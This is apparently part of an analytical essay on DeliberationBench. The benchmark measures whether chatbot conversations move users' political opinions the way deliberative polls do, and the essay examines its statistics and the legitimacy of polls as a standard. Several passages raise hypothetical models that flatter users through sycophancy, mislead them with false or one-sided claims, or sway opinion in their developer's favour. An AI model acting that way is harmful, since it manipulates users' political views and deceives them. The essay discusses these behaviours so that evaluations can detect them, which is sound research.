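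It is less certain that deliberation always narrows the spread of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied the Meta forum that supplies the chatbot questions. It found that control groups that only answered the surveys also converged, while the people who deliberated sometimes converged and sometimes diverged. A fall in spread between two surveys is therefore not necessarily caused by deliberation, nor is a rise in the AI experiment necessarily caused by the chatbot.

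Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the AI conversations did not bring the parties together. If a model encourages both supporters and opponents of the wealth tax, both may leave more confident in their views. A simpler explanation is the difference in setting. A deliberative poll puts supporters and opponents in the same room for days, while each chatbot user had a ten-minute conversation alone. Scoring how much the model agreed with the user in each transcript could help separate the two explanations. If sycophancy is responsible, people should move further towards their original side when the model agrees with them more.

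### Six similar models

The six models influenced people in similar ways. For each topic, Hewitt and colleagues used a multivariate analysis of variance to test whether the models' average shifts differed when all the topic's questions were taken together. Only one topic, fossil fuel targets, showed a significant difference (p = 0.01), and it was not significant after correcting for the 12 tests. If the models' effects were identical and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

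These tests could have missed fairly large differences. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes on US policy follow a bell curve, an average absolute change of 0.94 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The difference between two models on one question then has a standard error of about 1.2 × √(2/43), or 0.26 points. A difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.7 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is large given that the average person's rating moved by less than a point, including random variation. Pooling the topics gives about 500 people per model and a more precise comparison of the overall size of the changes, which also looked similar across models.

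Participants rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures. These ratings did not correspond to detectable differences in how opinions changed, so user ratings would be a poor substitute for measuring influence.

### Testing new models without thousands of people

All six models date from 2025, and Hewitt and colleagues call their results a snapshot. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope that developers will include DeliberationBench results in model cards, the documents that describe a new model, as a check and not as a training target. Repeating the experiment for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Kroner Dale's team plans to replace most of the human participants with simulated users. An unusual result in the simulation would trigger an experiment on people.

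A recent attempt to simulate a deliberative poll gives reason for caution. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six language models, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real participants' survey records, gave them summaries of the arguments and had them debate for three rounds. Among real participants who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59.2% at the end. In the simulated panels, support for resuming ranged from 28.7% to 89.0% at the start and from 30.6% to 49.1% at the end, so all six finished with a majority for halting construction, unlike the real panel.

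The debate did not consistently bring the simulated citizens closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone. This test covered one question in one country, and simulating a debate among citizens differs from simulating a chat with an AI model. But DeliberationBench depends on shifts of a few tenths of a point, so simulated users would have to reproduce changes of opinion far more accurately than these simulated citizens did. Kroner Dale and colleagues intend to check their simulated users against data from human experiments. The 4,088 conversations they already have are an obvious place to start. Passing that check would not show that the simulation also works for a new model that influences people in an unfamiliar way.

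## Are deliberative polls a sound standard for judging influence?

Agreement with a deliberative poll is reassuring only if the poll itself changed people's minds in a good way. Hewitt and colleagues think that it does. The procedure doesn't belong to any party, participants learn about the topic, and they change their minds by recognising reasons and not because somebody steers them. The argument for judging language models by these polls has three premises:

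1. Opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of information, reasons and discussion.
2. Change from those sources is legitimate, whatever its direction.
3. If a model moves average opinion the same way, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate too.

Kroner Dale and colleagues openly ask readers to assume the first of these. *Change for the Better*, a paper on how deliberation changes opinions, finds the same "buried premise" in the general case for deliberative institutions. Deliberation wastes resources if opinions change for reasons with no moral value, and it worsens inequality if they change through social power or conformity.

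### Why do participants change their minds?

In America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas, participants' views often changed a lot, while a control group from the same national panel of voters hardly changed its views. One proposal, also in DeliberationBench, would have the government fund a bond for every newborn child. Democrats' average support fell from 6.82 to 3.51 on the ten-point scale, and Republicans' fell from 2.68 to 1.35. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of some progressive proposals, given the national debt.

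The control group can't show which part of the weekend caused such changes. Reading the briefing materials probably isn't enough to cause them, since Fishkin and colleagues cite polls that tested the parts separately and found little or no change among people who received only information. This fits the premise, which also counts discussion as a good source of change, but discussion is also where group pressure would occur.

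The first deliberative poll gives some evidence that learning contributes to opinion change. In 1994, 301 people met in Manchester to discuss crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell compared the participants' opinions with their answers to seven factual questions in *Considered Opinions*. On four of five policy measures, people who knew more at the end had moved further in the direction the whole sample moved. Someone who answered every question correctly moved about 7% to 10% of the scale further than someone who answered none correctly.

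The estimated effect of knowledge is modest. The average factual score rose by 9.7 percentage points. On police powers, where the estimated effect was largest, this gain would account for a shift of about 0.097 × 0.100, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average support for stronger police powers fell by 0.062, about six times as much. Seven true-or-false questions can capture only a little of what people learned in a weekend, so the true contribution of learning may be much larger. The researchers also used final knowledge scores rather than gains, because people who started with high scores had little room to improve. Some of the estimated effect may therefore come from differences between people who were already well informed and people who were not.

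*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) examines a 2009 poll in which 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days. Compared with a control group, they became more favourable to immigration, more pro-environment and more pro-European, and the differences remained about two months later. Sanders tested five possible explanations for these changes: the kind of people who attend, knowledge gains, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform, and the arguments of experts, politicians and other participants. None of them accounted for the changes. Of roughly 70 possible effects, four were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

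This is a serious problem for the first premise, though it doesn't refute it. Sanders measured the influence of arguments by asking participants what had clarified their thinking, and they may not know. The poll clearly changed opinions, but these data don't show whether good reasons were responsible. Goyal and colleagues provide more recent and more favorable evidence, linking opinion change in the Meta forum to participants' selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. This association doesn't establish that the arguments caused the change.

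### Group pressure

Deliberative polls have several protections against conformity. Participants never vote by a show of hands or try to reach a consensus, and they give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Moderators are trained to hide their own views. After the Dallas event, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

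In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of pressure in 21 polls. They had 2,601 cases, each one small group's opinions on one issue. If members were conforming, their opinions should usually have become more alike. If members were encouraging each other to take stronger positions, the group's average opinion should usually have moved towards the nearer extreme. If men, richer people or better-educated people were dominating, the average should usually have moved towards those members' initial views.

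| Possible distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Opinions became more alike | 59.5% |
| Average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% |
| Average moved towards the advantaged members' views | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the type of advantage |

Opinions converged slightly more often than not, but their spread fell by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence against strong and routine conformity. Fishkin, who invented the method, co-wrote the paper. The newest of the 21 polls dates from 2009, so they include none of DeliberationBench's four polls.

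The method can also miss distortions that push every group in the same direction, and these affect DeliberationBench. Suppose a charming expert tells all the groups in a poll that a wealth tax would be easy to collect, and support rises in every group. The method counts this as movement away from the nearer extreme in groups that started out opposed, and towards it in groups that started in favour. These movements can cancel out, leaving no sign of distortion, but DeliberationBench uses the poll's average shift, which includes the expert's full effect.

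Differences between small groups can also show how participants influenced each other. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* uses random assignment to small groups to estimate how the mix of members changed people's views on US fiscal policy. Applying that method to the benchmark's own polls would show how far their results depended on who was grouped together.

### Would another sample move the same way?

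A deliberative poll is a poor standard if a different few hundred citizens, hearing different experts, would have changed their views in the opposite direction. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume this would not happen. The best test comes from electricity companies in Texas, which held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 on how to meet future demand. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane compared the first three most closely in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (1999) because their questions were nearly identical. The table shows how average support for some of the policies changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

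| Policy | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil fuel plants | +0.18 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Import power | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Increase competition | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Use renewable energy | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Keep costs low | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

No question moved significantly in opposite directions in different polls. The sizes of the shifts varied more than their directions. For example, support for importing power rose more than three times as much in Abilene as in Corpus Christi. Comparing the polls with one another, as DeliberationBench compares models with polls, gives correlations of about 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 for the three pairs. These figures are rough because they come from only ten policy measures, but they suggest that even a second poll would not match the first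 perfectly.

The agreement is impressive because so much else differed. Of the 231 experts who appeared across the eight events, 141 appeared only once, so one charismatic speaker cannot explain the pattern. But these polls had no control groups, and on average fewer than 8% of the people the organisers tried to interview attended. Most participants also arrived knowing little about electricity planning. Results on taxes and voting rules may be less predictable, because people bring party loyalties to those topics. Repeating one of the benchmark's own polls would therefore be a stronger test.

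Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that many assemblies are too small to represent a population, with a median of 40 participants in an international database. DeliberationBench's polls are much larger, but Spada and Peixoto also note that people who talk to each other no longer provide independent evidence. The voters in Dallas stayed in groups of about 13, so their final opinions came from roughly 40 separate conversations.

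### Is the change legitimate whatever its direction?

People who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to think about them. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) present deliberative polling as a replacement for philosophical thought experiments. Researchers can observe what real citizens conclude after discussion, instead of asking what citizens would choose if they didn't know their own place in society (the "veil of ignorance").

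The procedure is harder to accept for someone who dislikes the conclusions it keeps producing. In Dallas, the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer rose from 58% to 75%. Opinion also became more sympathetic to immigrants on most of the other sharply partisan immigration proposals, and it moved the same way in the European poll. Someone who favours less immigration might reasonably suspect that the briefing materials or the experts were biased.

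Over the same weekend, Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, so the event didn't simply push everyone to the left. One chapter of the briefing could still have been slanted even if others were fair. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into the materials and cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". Organisers try to limit the problem by having people on opposing sides check the text. In Texas, environmentalists, consumer groups, the oil industry and large industrial customers all had to agree that it was balanced.

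According to Spada and Peixoto, the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that participants who change their minds in a deliberative poll no longer represent the public, because the public hasn't changed its mind. Fishkin's side replies that the polls are meant to show what the public would think under better conditions, not to represent its unconsidered opinions.

Lafont's objection is strongest when an assembly claims the authority to decide for everyone else. DeliberationBench uses the polls only as a comparison for what happens when people talk to a chatbot. But her point still raises a question about individual users, since someone who values low taxes above everything else may have no reason to change their mind just because a group of strangers did.

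Spada and Peixoto quote practitioners who fear that assemblies reproduce existing inequalities of power. The finding that groups did not usually move towards the views of men or of richer and better-educated members is good evidence against one version of this worry, but it doesn't cover who chose the questions or which proposals were left off the list.

Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that communitarian or Confucian traditions may have other ideas about good influence. The procedure can work in other places. The 21 polls in *Deliberative Distortions?* include one on public works in the Chinese township of Zeguo, and the results outside the English-speaking democracies were only trivially different. But people there may not regard it as the right standard. Someone might think, for example, that on a moral question it is better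 to follow a religious teacher than to weigh arguments with strangers.

Researchers could test whether even American users would accept deliberative polls as a standard. The survey by Stray and colleagues asked people on both sides which chatbot answers they approved of. A similar survey could describe a deliberative poll without revealing its result and ask respondents whether they would trust such a poll as a basis for judging a chatbot.

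### The same shift for different reasons

Suppose a model falsely tells users that the bond for newborns would double the national debt, and support falls, as it did in the Dallas poll. Because DeliberationBench compares average shifts, it would count this fall as agreement with the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model may change views through a very different process, and Kroner Dale and colleagues give faulty arguments and one-sided presentations as examples.

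How much a match should reassure anyone depends on how often a bad influence would produce it:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match if the influence is good) / P(match if it is bad)

If an honest and informative model would match the poll's direction on 75% of questions, and a misleading one on 50%, each match multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 1.5 (treating the questions as independent). But a misleading model might happen to favour the same side as the poll's participants. If it also matched on 75% of questions, the factor would be 1, and the agreement would not be evidence of honesty.

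That possibility is realistic, since models and briefing materials may draw on the same mainstream sources and share their blind spots. The most informative questions are therefore those where a poll moved opinion against the model's usual lean. Many models lean left on questionnaires, and several left-wing proposals in the benchmark lost support among Democrats in 2019. Democrats' average support fell from 8.16 to 7.33 for the wealth tax and from 7.58 to 6.47 for free college tuition, while Republican support hardly changed. A model that pushed its own left-wing views would tend to raise support for these proposals, so slant would be an unlikely explanation if support fell.

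A model's influence can also differ from a poll's because the model's is better. For example, if a poll's briefing greatly underestimated the cost of new nuclear reactors, participants' support for them might rise, while a model with more recent figures might reduce support. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be wrong to penalize the model for this, and recommend investigating large differences individually. They would be especially concerned about a difference that benefited the model's developer.

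### When a poll goes out of date

A standard based on deliberative polls can quickly become outdated. A benchmark built on the early Texas polls, for example, would have been misleading within about two years. Support for competition between electricity companies fell in all three of those polls, which were held before deregulation became a serious political issue in the state. In the later polls, where briefings and expert panels dealt directly with deregulation, support sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and most of the changes were not significant.

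Hewitt and colleagues sensibly left out the immigration questions as outdated, but this removed a subject on which deliberation had shifted opinion a long way in 2019. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States, for instance, fell from 79% to 40%. If border policy or the number of arrivals has changed since then, a new group hearing current evidence might move much less, or in the opposite direction. A model that gave users up-to-date facts would then look wrong compared with the 2019 poll.

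Participants' starting views can change too. If most Democrats had since read about the cost of bonds for newborns and turned against them, a conversation with a model could hardly produce the fall in support seen in Dallas. The questions about chatbots are particularly vulnerable to this problem, because they date from 2023 and the technology has changed so much since. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark needs a continual supply of new polls, which would require more funding for the groups that run them.

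People's opinions after a poll may not last either. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants again about a year later and found that their voting intentions differed significantly from the control group's. But some other effects had faded, and a PolicyEd teaching page includes a question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". Perhaps they forgot good reasons once they returned to their usual news and friends, or perhaps the mood of the weekend had swayed them more than the arguments did. DeliberationBench uses the answers people gave just before they went home, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

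### Other standards for good influence

The simplest alternative is to require no change at all, so that a model passes if its users leave with the opinions they brought. This standard needs no poll and no judgment about which opinions are better. The objection is that it treats learning as harm. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that rewarding models for keeping views the same might lead the models to prevent people from changing their minds, even when those people want to. A model could pass by withholding a fact a user asked for.

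Another standard would let a model change minds as long as it moves people left and right by the same amount. This would catch a chatbot that promotes one party, but it fails when the evidence favours one side. If a proposed tax cut would raise far less money than its supporters believe, an honest explanation should reduce support more often than it increases it, and a model could equalise the effects only by hiding or distorting the evidence. Deliberative polls would also fail this test. In Dallas, the average Republican rating of the proposal to admit fewer refugees fell by 2.33 points and the average Democratic rating by 0.91, with no opposite movement to offset these declines.

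Researchers could measure whether conversations make users' beliefs more accurate by asking factual questions before and after, and reward models whose users get more of them right. This is practical to measure, since Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and others which found that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. It would also catch the lie about the national debt if the questionnaire asked about it. But facts alone don't settle most policy questions. Two people can agree on how much a wealth tax would raise and disagree about whether it is fair. A model can also mislead users by telling them only the facts that help one side. Kroner Dale and colleagues recommend using DeliberationBench alongside tests of accuracy and tests of whether a model represents different viewpoints fairly.

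**Change that users endorse on reflection.** This comes closest to what the other standards are trying to capture. *Deliberative Distortions?* includes a formal version, in which A is the attitude a person holds and A* is the attitude they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

If someone's A* is 0.5 and a conversation moves them from 0.8 to 0.6, appropriateness rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The same conversation would be harmful for a person whose A* is 0.9. But nobody can observe A*, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge. Asking users whether they are happy with a change is a poor substitute, because successful manipulation would leave them happy too.

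A deliberative poll is meant to estimate the average A* of a population by giving some of its members more information and time than usual. It can't estimate A* for a particular user. Researchers could estimate this better by returning to users a few weeks after a conversation, showing them a fact-check and the best opposing arguments, and asking whether they still accept the change in their opinion. A model whose influence depended on false claims should do badly on that test, even if it had moved average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll.

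## What does a negative correlation show?

DeliberationBench found positive correlations between the polls' shifts and the models', but a future model could produce a negative one. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a correlation of zero would be a cause for concern, and a negative one especially so. They don't treat either result as conclusive about the model, and they don't claim that a correlation of +1 is ideal. Hewitt and colleagues would treat a large divergence from the polls as a possible sign of bias or manipulation, but they allow that the model might have informed people better than the poll did.

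A correlation near zero can come from a model that changes many people's minds in directions unrelated to the poll's, or from a model that changes nobody's mind, so that its measured shifts are only random variation. The value of r alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the size of the changes with those in the travel group would.

A negative correlation is also ambiguous, partly because r measures something narrower than agreement.

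### The same direction, but r = −1

Five of the benchmark's energy questions ask whether the United States should "dramatically accelerate" the use of a particular energy source. The table uses four of them, with invented numbers. "Standard" is the average change in the poll, and "model" is the average change after AI conversations.

| Proposal: accelerate the use of | Standard | Model |
|---|---|---|
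| Solar energy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Wind power on land | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Offshore wind power | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Geothermal energy | +1.0 | +0.2 |

Support rises for every proposal in both columns, yet r is −1. The formula first subtracts each column's average, 0.7 for the standard and 0.35 for the model, leaving −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 for the standard and +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 for the model. Multiplying each proposal's two differences and adding the products gives −0.10. The squared differences add up to 0.20 for the standard and 0.05 for the model, and the square root of 0.20 × 0.05 is 0.10, so r = −0.10 / 0.10 = −1.

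The result is correct, but r shows only that the model had its largest effect where the poll had its smallest. Psychologists met the same problem when they compared people's scores across a set of tests. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) describes three components of such a set: its level (the average), its scatter (how widely the scores spread) and its shape (which scores are higher than which). The ordinary correlation ignores level and scatter, so it mainly compares shapes.

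The last two questions could instead propose to slow down offshore wind and geothermal energy. If people answer consistently, a rise of 0.8 then becomes a fall of 0.8. The standard's values become +0.4, +0.6, −0.8 and −1.0, and the model's become +0.5, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Everyone holds the same opinions as before, but the averages are now −0.2 and +0.1. The products of the distances from these averages add up to 0.96, and the squared distances add up to 2.0 and 0.5, so r = 0.96 / √(2.0 × 0.5) = +0.96.

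Four questions allow 16 combinations of original and reversed wordings. Fourteen give an r between +0.77 and +0.96. The other two, in which the questions are all original or all reversed, give an r of −1. A negative correlation is therefore least informative when all the shifts in both columns have the same sign.

DeliberationBench is partly protected, because some of its questions, such as those on tax, point in different directions. But all 12 energy questions propose eliminating fossil fuel use or emissions, or expanding alternatives, and all four benefit questions propose new or larger benefits. The direction of some scales is arbitrary. One chatbot question asks people to place themselves between "never" human-like and "as human-like as possible", and the ends could just as well be swapped. Hewitt and colleagues took their questions from the polls, so they could not pick wordings that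 suited the models, but the poll organisers' choices still affect r.

### A version that ignores wording

Budescu calls this dependence on the direction of the scales a clear weakness, and mentions an index by Cohen from 1969 that doesn't change when a scale is reversed. A simple way to get that property is to enter every question twice, once in each wording. Both averages are then zero, and the formula reduces to:

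uncentred correlation = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the standard and the model's shift on question i. Software manuals such as RDocumentation's *Tucker's Congruence Coefficient* give the same formula, and Abdi (2022) traces it to Cyril Burt, who called it the "unadjusted correlation". In the energy example, the coefficient is 0.88 / √(2.16 × 0.54), or +0.81, and reversing the direction of any question doesn't change it.

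The uncentred coefficient counts any general drift as agreement. If people tend to give higher ratings the second time they see a survey, every shift will be positive in both studies, and the coefficient will be high even if neither the poll nor the model persuaded anyone. Subtracting the control group's shift on each question before calculating the coefficient would remove most of that drift. Researchers would do best to report both the centred and uncentred coefficients, since a large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual questions.

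### Opposite directions, and larger shifts

A model can also move people in the opposite direction from the poll on every question and get a perfect score. If all four of the original model values are made negative, they become −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, and support falls wherever it rose in the poll. The sign change also reverses the order of the values, making −0.2 the highest and −0.5 the lowest, so r is +1. As *Distinguishing correlation from the coefficient of determination* (2025) explains, multiplying one variable by a negative number flips the sign of r but doesn't change its size.

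Multiplying every shift by the same positive number doesn't change r. If the model's influence were three times as strong, with shifts of +1.5, +1.2, +0.9 and +0.6, r would still be −1.

| Case | r | Uncentred | Same direction as the poll | Average size of the model's shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −1 | +0.81 | 4 of 4 | 0.35 |
| Last two questions reversed | +0.96 | +0.81 | 4 of 4 | 0.35 |
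| Model values made negative | +1 | −0.81 | 0 of 4 | 0.35 |
| Original model values tripled | −1 | +0.81 | 4 of 4 | 1.05 |

Neither coefficient shows whether a model changes opinion slightly or greatly. The distance between the two sets of shifts (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) does depend on their size, but it would penalise a model for moving people less than the poll did. That is not a fault, because nobody expects a ten-minute chat to change opinion as much as a weekend of discussion. The distance is 0.97 for the original numbers, but a model that moved people exactly a quarter as far as the poll on every question would have a worse distance of 1.10.

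Judging direction and size separately is more useful. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) does this for simulated people. Wali and Tayyab had five language models play participants in the 2019 poll, gave these simulated participants balanced briefing materials, and compared the changes in their answers with the changes in the real participants' answers. They classified each question as a match, an overshoot (the right direction but much too far), a reversal or rigidity (almost no change).

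On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The other three models' personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the personas only got the briefing, while the people in Dallas also spent a weekend talking to each other. These results also concern how well models imitate people rather than how they influence them, but the same four categories would work for DeliberationBench.

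They would also show which questions account for any disagreement. GPT-5.1 reversed the human direction on four of the five questions about the other party but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions. A single correlation across all the questions could easily have hidden this difference.

Wali and Tayyab's results also show why a control condition is useful. When they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile, so something other than political information had changed their answers.

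### How uncertain is a small negative correlation?

If a new model had an r of −0.2 over the 29 US policy questions, the 95% interval for r would run from about −0.53 to +0.18, which includes both moderate disagreement with the polls and weak agreement. This interval comes from the conversion used earlier for Anthropic's graders, which gives z = −0.203 with a standard error of 1 / √26, or 0.196. Even a very strong correlation is uncertain in a small sample. In an example from Penn State's *An Approximate Confidence Interval for Rho*, a correlation of 0.84 among ten students has an interval of 0.45 to 0.96.

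The calculation treats the 29 questions as independent, but they cover only six topics, and opinions on related questions tend to be correlated. The table shows how the interval changes if the 29 questions provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent questions.

| Equivalent number of independent questions | 95% interval for r = −0.2 | r needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|
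| 29 | −0.53 to +0.18 | −0.37 or lower |
| 15 | −0.65 to +0.35 | −0.51 or lower |
| 6 | −0.87 to +0.73 | −0.81 or lower |

The true uncertainty is somewhere between the first row and the last, depending on how similar the shifts within a topic are. One way to estimate it is to repeatedly draw whole topics at random and recalculate r each time. Desai and colleagues did this with families of related models when they compared benchmarks. With only six topics the estimate would be rough, but it would reflect the uncertainty better than an interval that doesn't account for topics.

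Recruiting more participants would not solve this problem. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives an example with five samples of fish extract, each measured repeatedly. With one measurement per sample, the correlation between two chemical signals could come out anywhere from −1 to +1. Averaging several measurements per sample narrowed the range, but it remained wide because there were still only five samples. In DeliberationBench, the questions correspond to the samples and the participants to the repeated measurements. More participants would make the estimate of each shift more precise, but adding points to the chart requires new questions on new topics.

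Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If one model had an r of +0.3 and another had −0.1, the difference would be too small to conclude that one agrees with the polls more than the other. On the z scale, they would differ by 0.41, with a standard error of √(2/26), or 0.28, even if all 29 questions were independent. That is a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. A proper test would also account for the fact that both models are compared with the same poll results.

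### What noise does to r

Random error in the shifts pulls r towards zero. Trafimow (2016), in *The attenuation of correlation coefficients*, gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that doesn't come from error, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true correlation is 0.7, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the standard and 0.5 for the model's shifts, the expected measured correlation is 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.38.

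The relevant reliability belongs to the average shifts on the questions, not to the answers of individual people. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* makes the same distinction between scores for people and scores for test items. It matters because averaging can produce a reliable shift from very noisy individual answers. Suppose that the true shifts on different questions have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For the six models together, with about 256 people per topic, each average shift has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so:

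reliability = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.9

For one model, with about 43 people per topic, the standard error is roughly 0.18 and the reliability falls to about 0.55. If the polls' shifts had a reliability of 0.8 and the true correlation were 0.7, the expected correlation would be 0.59 for the six pooled models but only 0.46 for one model. A developer who tests one new model with a small sample should therefore expect a lower correlation than Hewitt and colleagues found for the pooled models, even if the new model influences people in the same way.

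Noise shrinks negative correlations toward zero, as it does positive ones. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a true correlation of −0.7 would appear as about −0.38, so a noisy experiment can make a serious disagreement look mild.

Independent noise, however large, does not reverse the sign of a correlation on average, but a positive relationship can still come out negative by chance in a single experiment. If the expected correlation is 0.38, the probability of an r below zero is about 2% with 29 independent questions, 8% with 15 and 24% with six. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for a strongly negative result, but together with a small number of topics it could well explain a slightly negative one.

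Researchers can estimate the true correlation by reversing the formula, which means dividing the observed correlation by √0.30. An r of −0.2 then becomes −0.37. But the ends of the interval must also be divided by √0.30, which widens it from [−0.53, +0.18] to about [−0.96, +0.33]. The correction moves the estimate further from zero without strengthening the evidence for a negative relationship.

### Eight explanations and how to check them

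A negative correlation on DeliberationBench could have any of the causes in this table, or several at once.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate an interval that allows for the grouping into topics, then repeat the experiment, preferably with more topics |
| Question coding | Confirm that 0 and 10 mean the same in both datasets, and compare r with the uncentred version |
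| Ceiling effects | See how many people started near the end of the scale they would have to move towards |
| One extreme topic | Leave out each topic in turn and recalculate r |
| Outdated polls | Compare starting opinions and the facts in the briefing with those of today |
| A flaw in the standard | Compare the poll's shifts with its control group's and with those in another poll |
| A model that informs better than the poll did | Check the model's claims against current evidence and test what participants learned |
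| Harmful influence | Look for false or one-sided claims, and see whether opinions move back after a correction |

It makes sense to look first for problems that can be found in the existing data, and a coding mistake is the easiest of these to find. If 10 means strong support in the poll's data file but strong opposition in the experiment's, every model shift has the wrong sign, and a true correlation of +0.4 comes out as −0.4.

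Support for an already popular proposal has little room to rise, because someone who gives it 10 out of 10 cannot become more favourable. If a proposal was unfamiliar at the time of the poll and is very popular now, the poll may show a large rise and the model almost none. Hewitt and colleagues' supplement shows the share of opponents (0–3), moderates (4–6) and supporters (7–10) on each question before and after the conversations. Researchers could check whether r changes when they exclude questions that had little room for a rise because they started with few opponents or moderates.

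A negative correlation can also arise when opinion has moved towards a poll's results before the experiment, without reaching the end of the scale. Suppose a poll raised average support for three proposals from 7, 6 and 5 to 8, which are shifts of +1, +2 and +3. By the time of the experiment, support for the first proposal is still 7.0, but support for the other two has risen by itself to 7.3 and 7.6. A conversation with the model then moves people half of the remaining distance to 8, so the model's shifts are +0.50, +0.35 and +0.20. The correlation between the two sets of shifts is −1, although the model moves people towards the same opinions that the poll's participants reached. Comparing the starting averages in the two studies would show that opinion had changed before the experiment.

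A single question can make the correlation r negative even when the model matches the poll exactly on all the others. Suppose the shifts on four questions are +0.1, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4 in both the poll and the model, but on a fifth question the poll's shift is +1.5 and the model's is −0.8. Over all five questions r is −0.91, because the fifth is so far from the others. Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the values and so limits the influence of extreme ones, is exactly zero.

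Something similar could happen in DeliberationBench. Democrats' support for the bond for newborns fell by 3.31 points in the 2019 poll, compared with 0.83 for the wealth tax, so the benefits topic may have an outsized influence on r. If the correlation turns positive when researchers exclude that topic, they can't conclude that the model disagrees with the polls in general. But they shouldn't discard the topic, because the model may be misleading people about it.

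If the existing data don't explain the negative correlation, the problem may lie in the poll itself. Some of a poll's shift may come from answering the same survey twice, which is why its control group matters. For the 2023 Meta forum, Goyal and colleagues compared how closely people's rank order before the event matched their order afterwards. The match was weaker among those who deliberated than in the control group on 93% of the opinion questions, so deliberation rearranged opinions more than retaking the survey did. But this doesn't show that the average shifts went in a sensible direction. A second poll with different briefing materials would be a better test. If the model's shifts also correlate negatively with the second poll's, a mistake in the first briefing is a much less likely explanation.

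**Better or worse information.** The last two explanations in the table can produce identical numbers. In the earlier nuclear power example, support might fall after AI conversations because the model has more recent cost figures than the briefing, or because it exaggerates the danger of radiation. To find out which, somebody has to read the conversations and check the model's claims. It would also help to test people's knowledge before and after the chat, and to have a new group read the poll's briefing with updated cost figures. If that group also turns against nuclear power, the model was probably right to differ from the poll.

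The failure of the other seven explanations isn't enough to establish harmful influence, which needs evidence of its own, because the checks on those explanations are imperfect too. The chatbot questions offer a particularly clear warning sign. One asks whether chatbots should use additional data, such as a user's online activity, to personalise their interactions. If people became less favourable to this in the poll but more favourable after talking to a model, the change would serve the interests of the model's developer, who should investigate it even if the overall correlation is positive.

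### When two benchmarks rank models in opposite orders

A negative correlation can also occur between two benchmarks, where each data point is a model instead of a question. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. Some of the conflicting bias tests described earlier might show this if they covered enough of the same models.

A negative correlation can arise because two benchmarks score in opposite directions. A low score is good on OpenAI's bias test, while a high score is good on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. If both tests put the models in the same order from best to worst, the correlation between their published scores would be negative. Desai and colleagues avoid this by inverting some benchmarks, so that a higher score always means more desirable behaviour.

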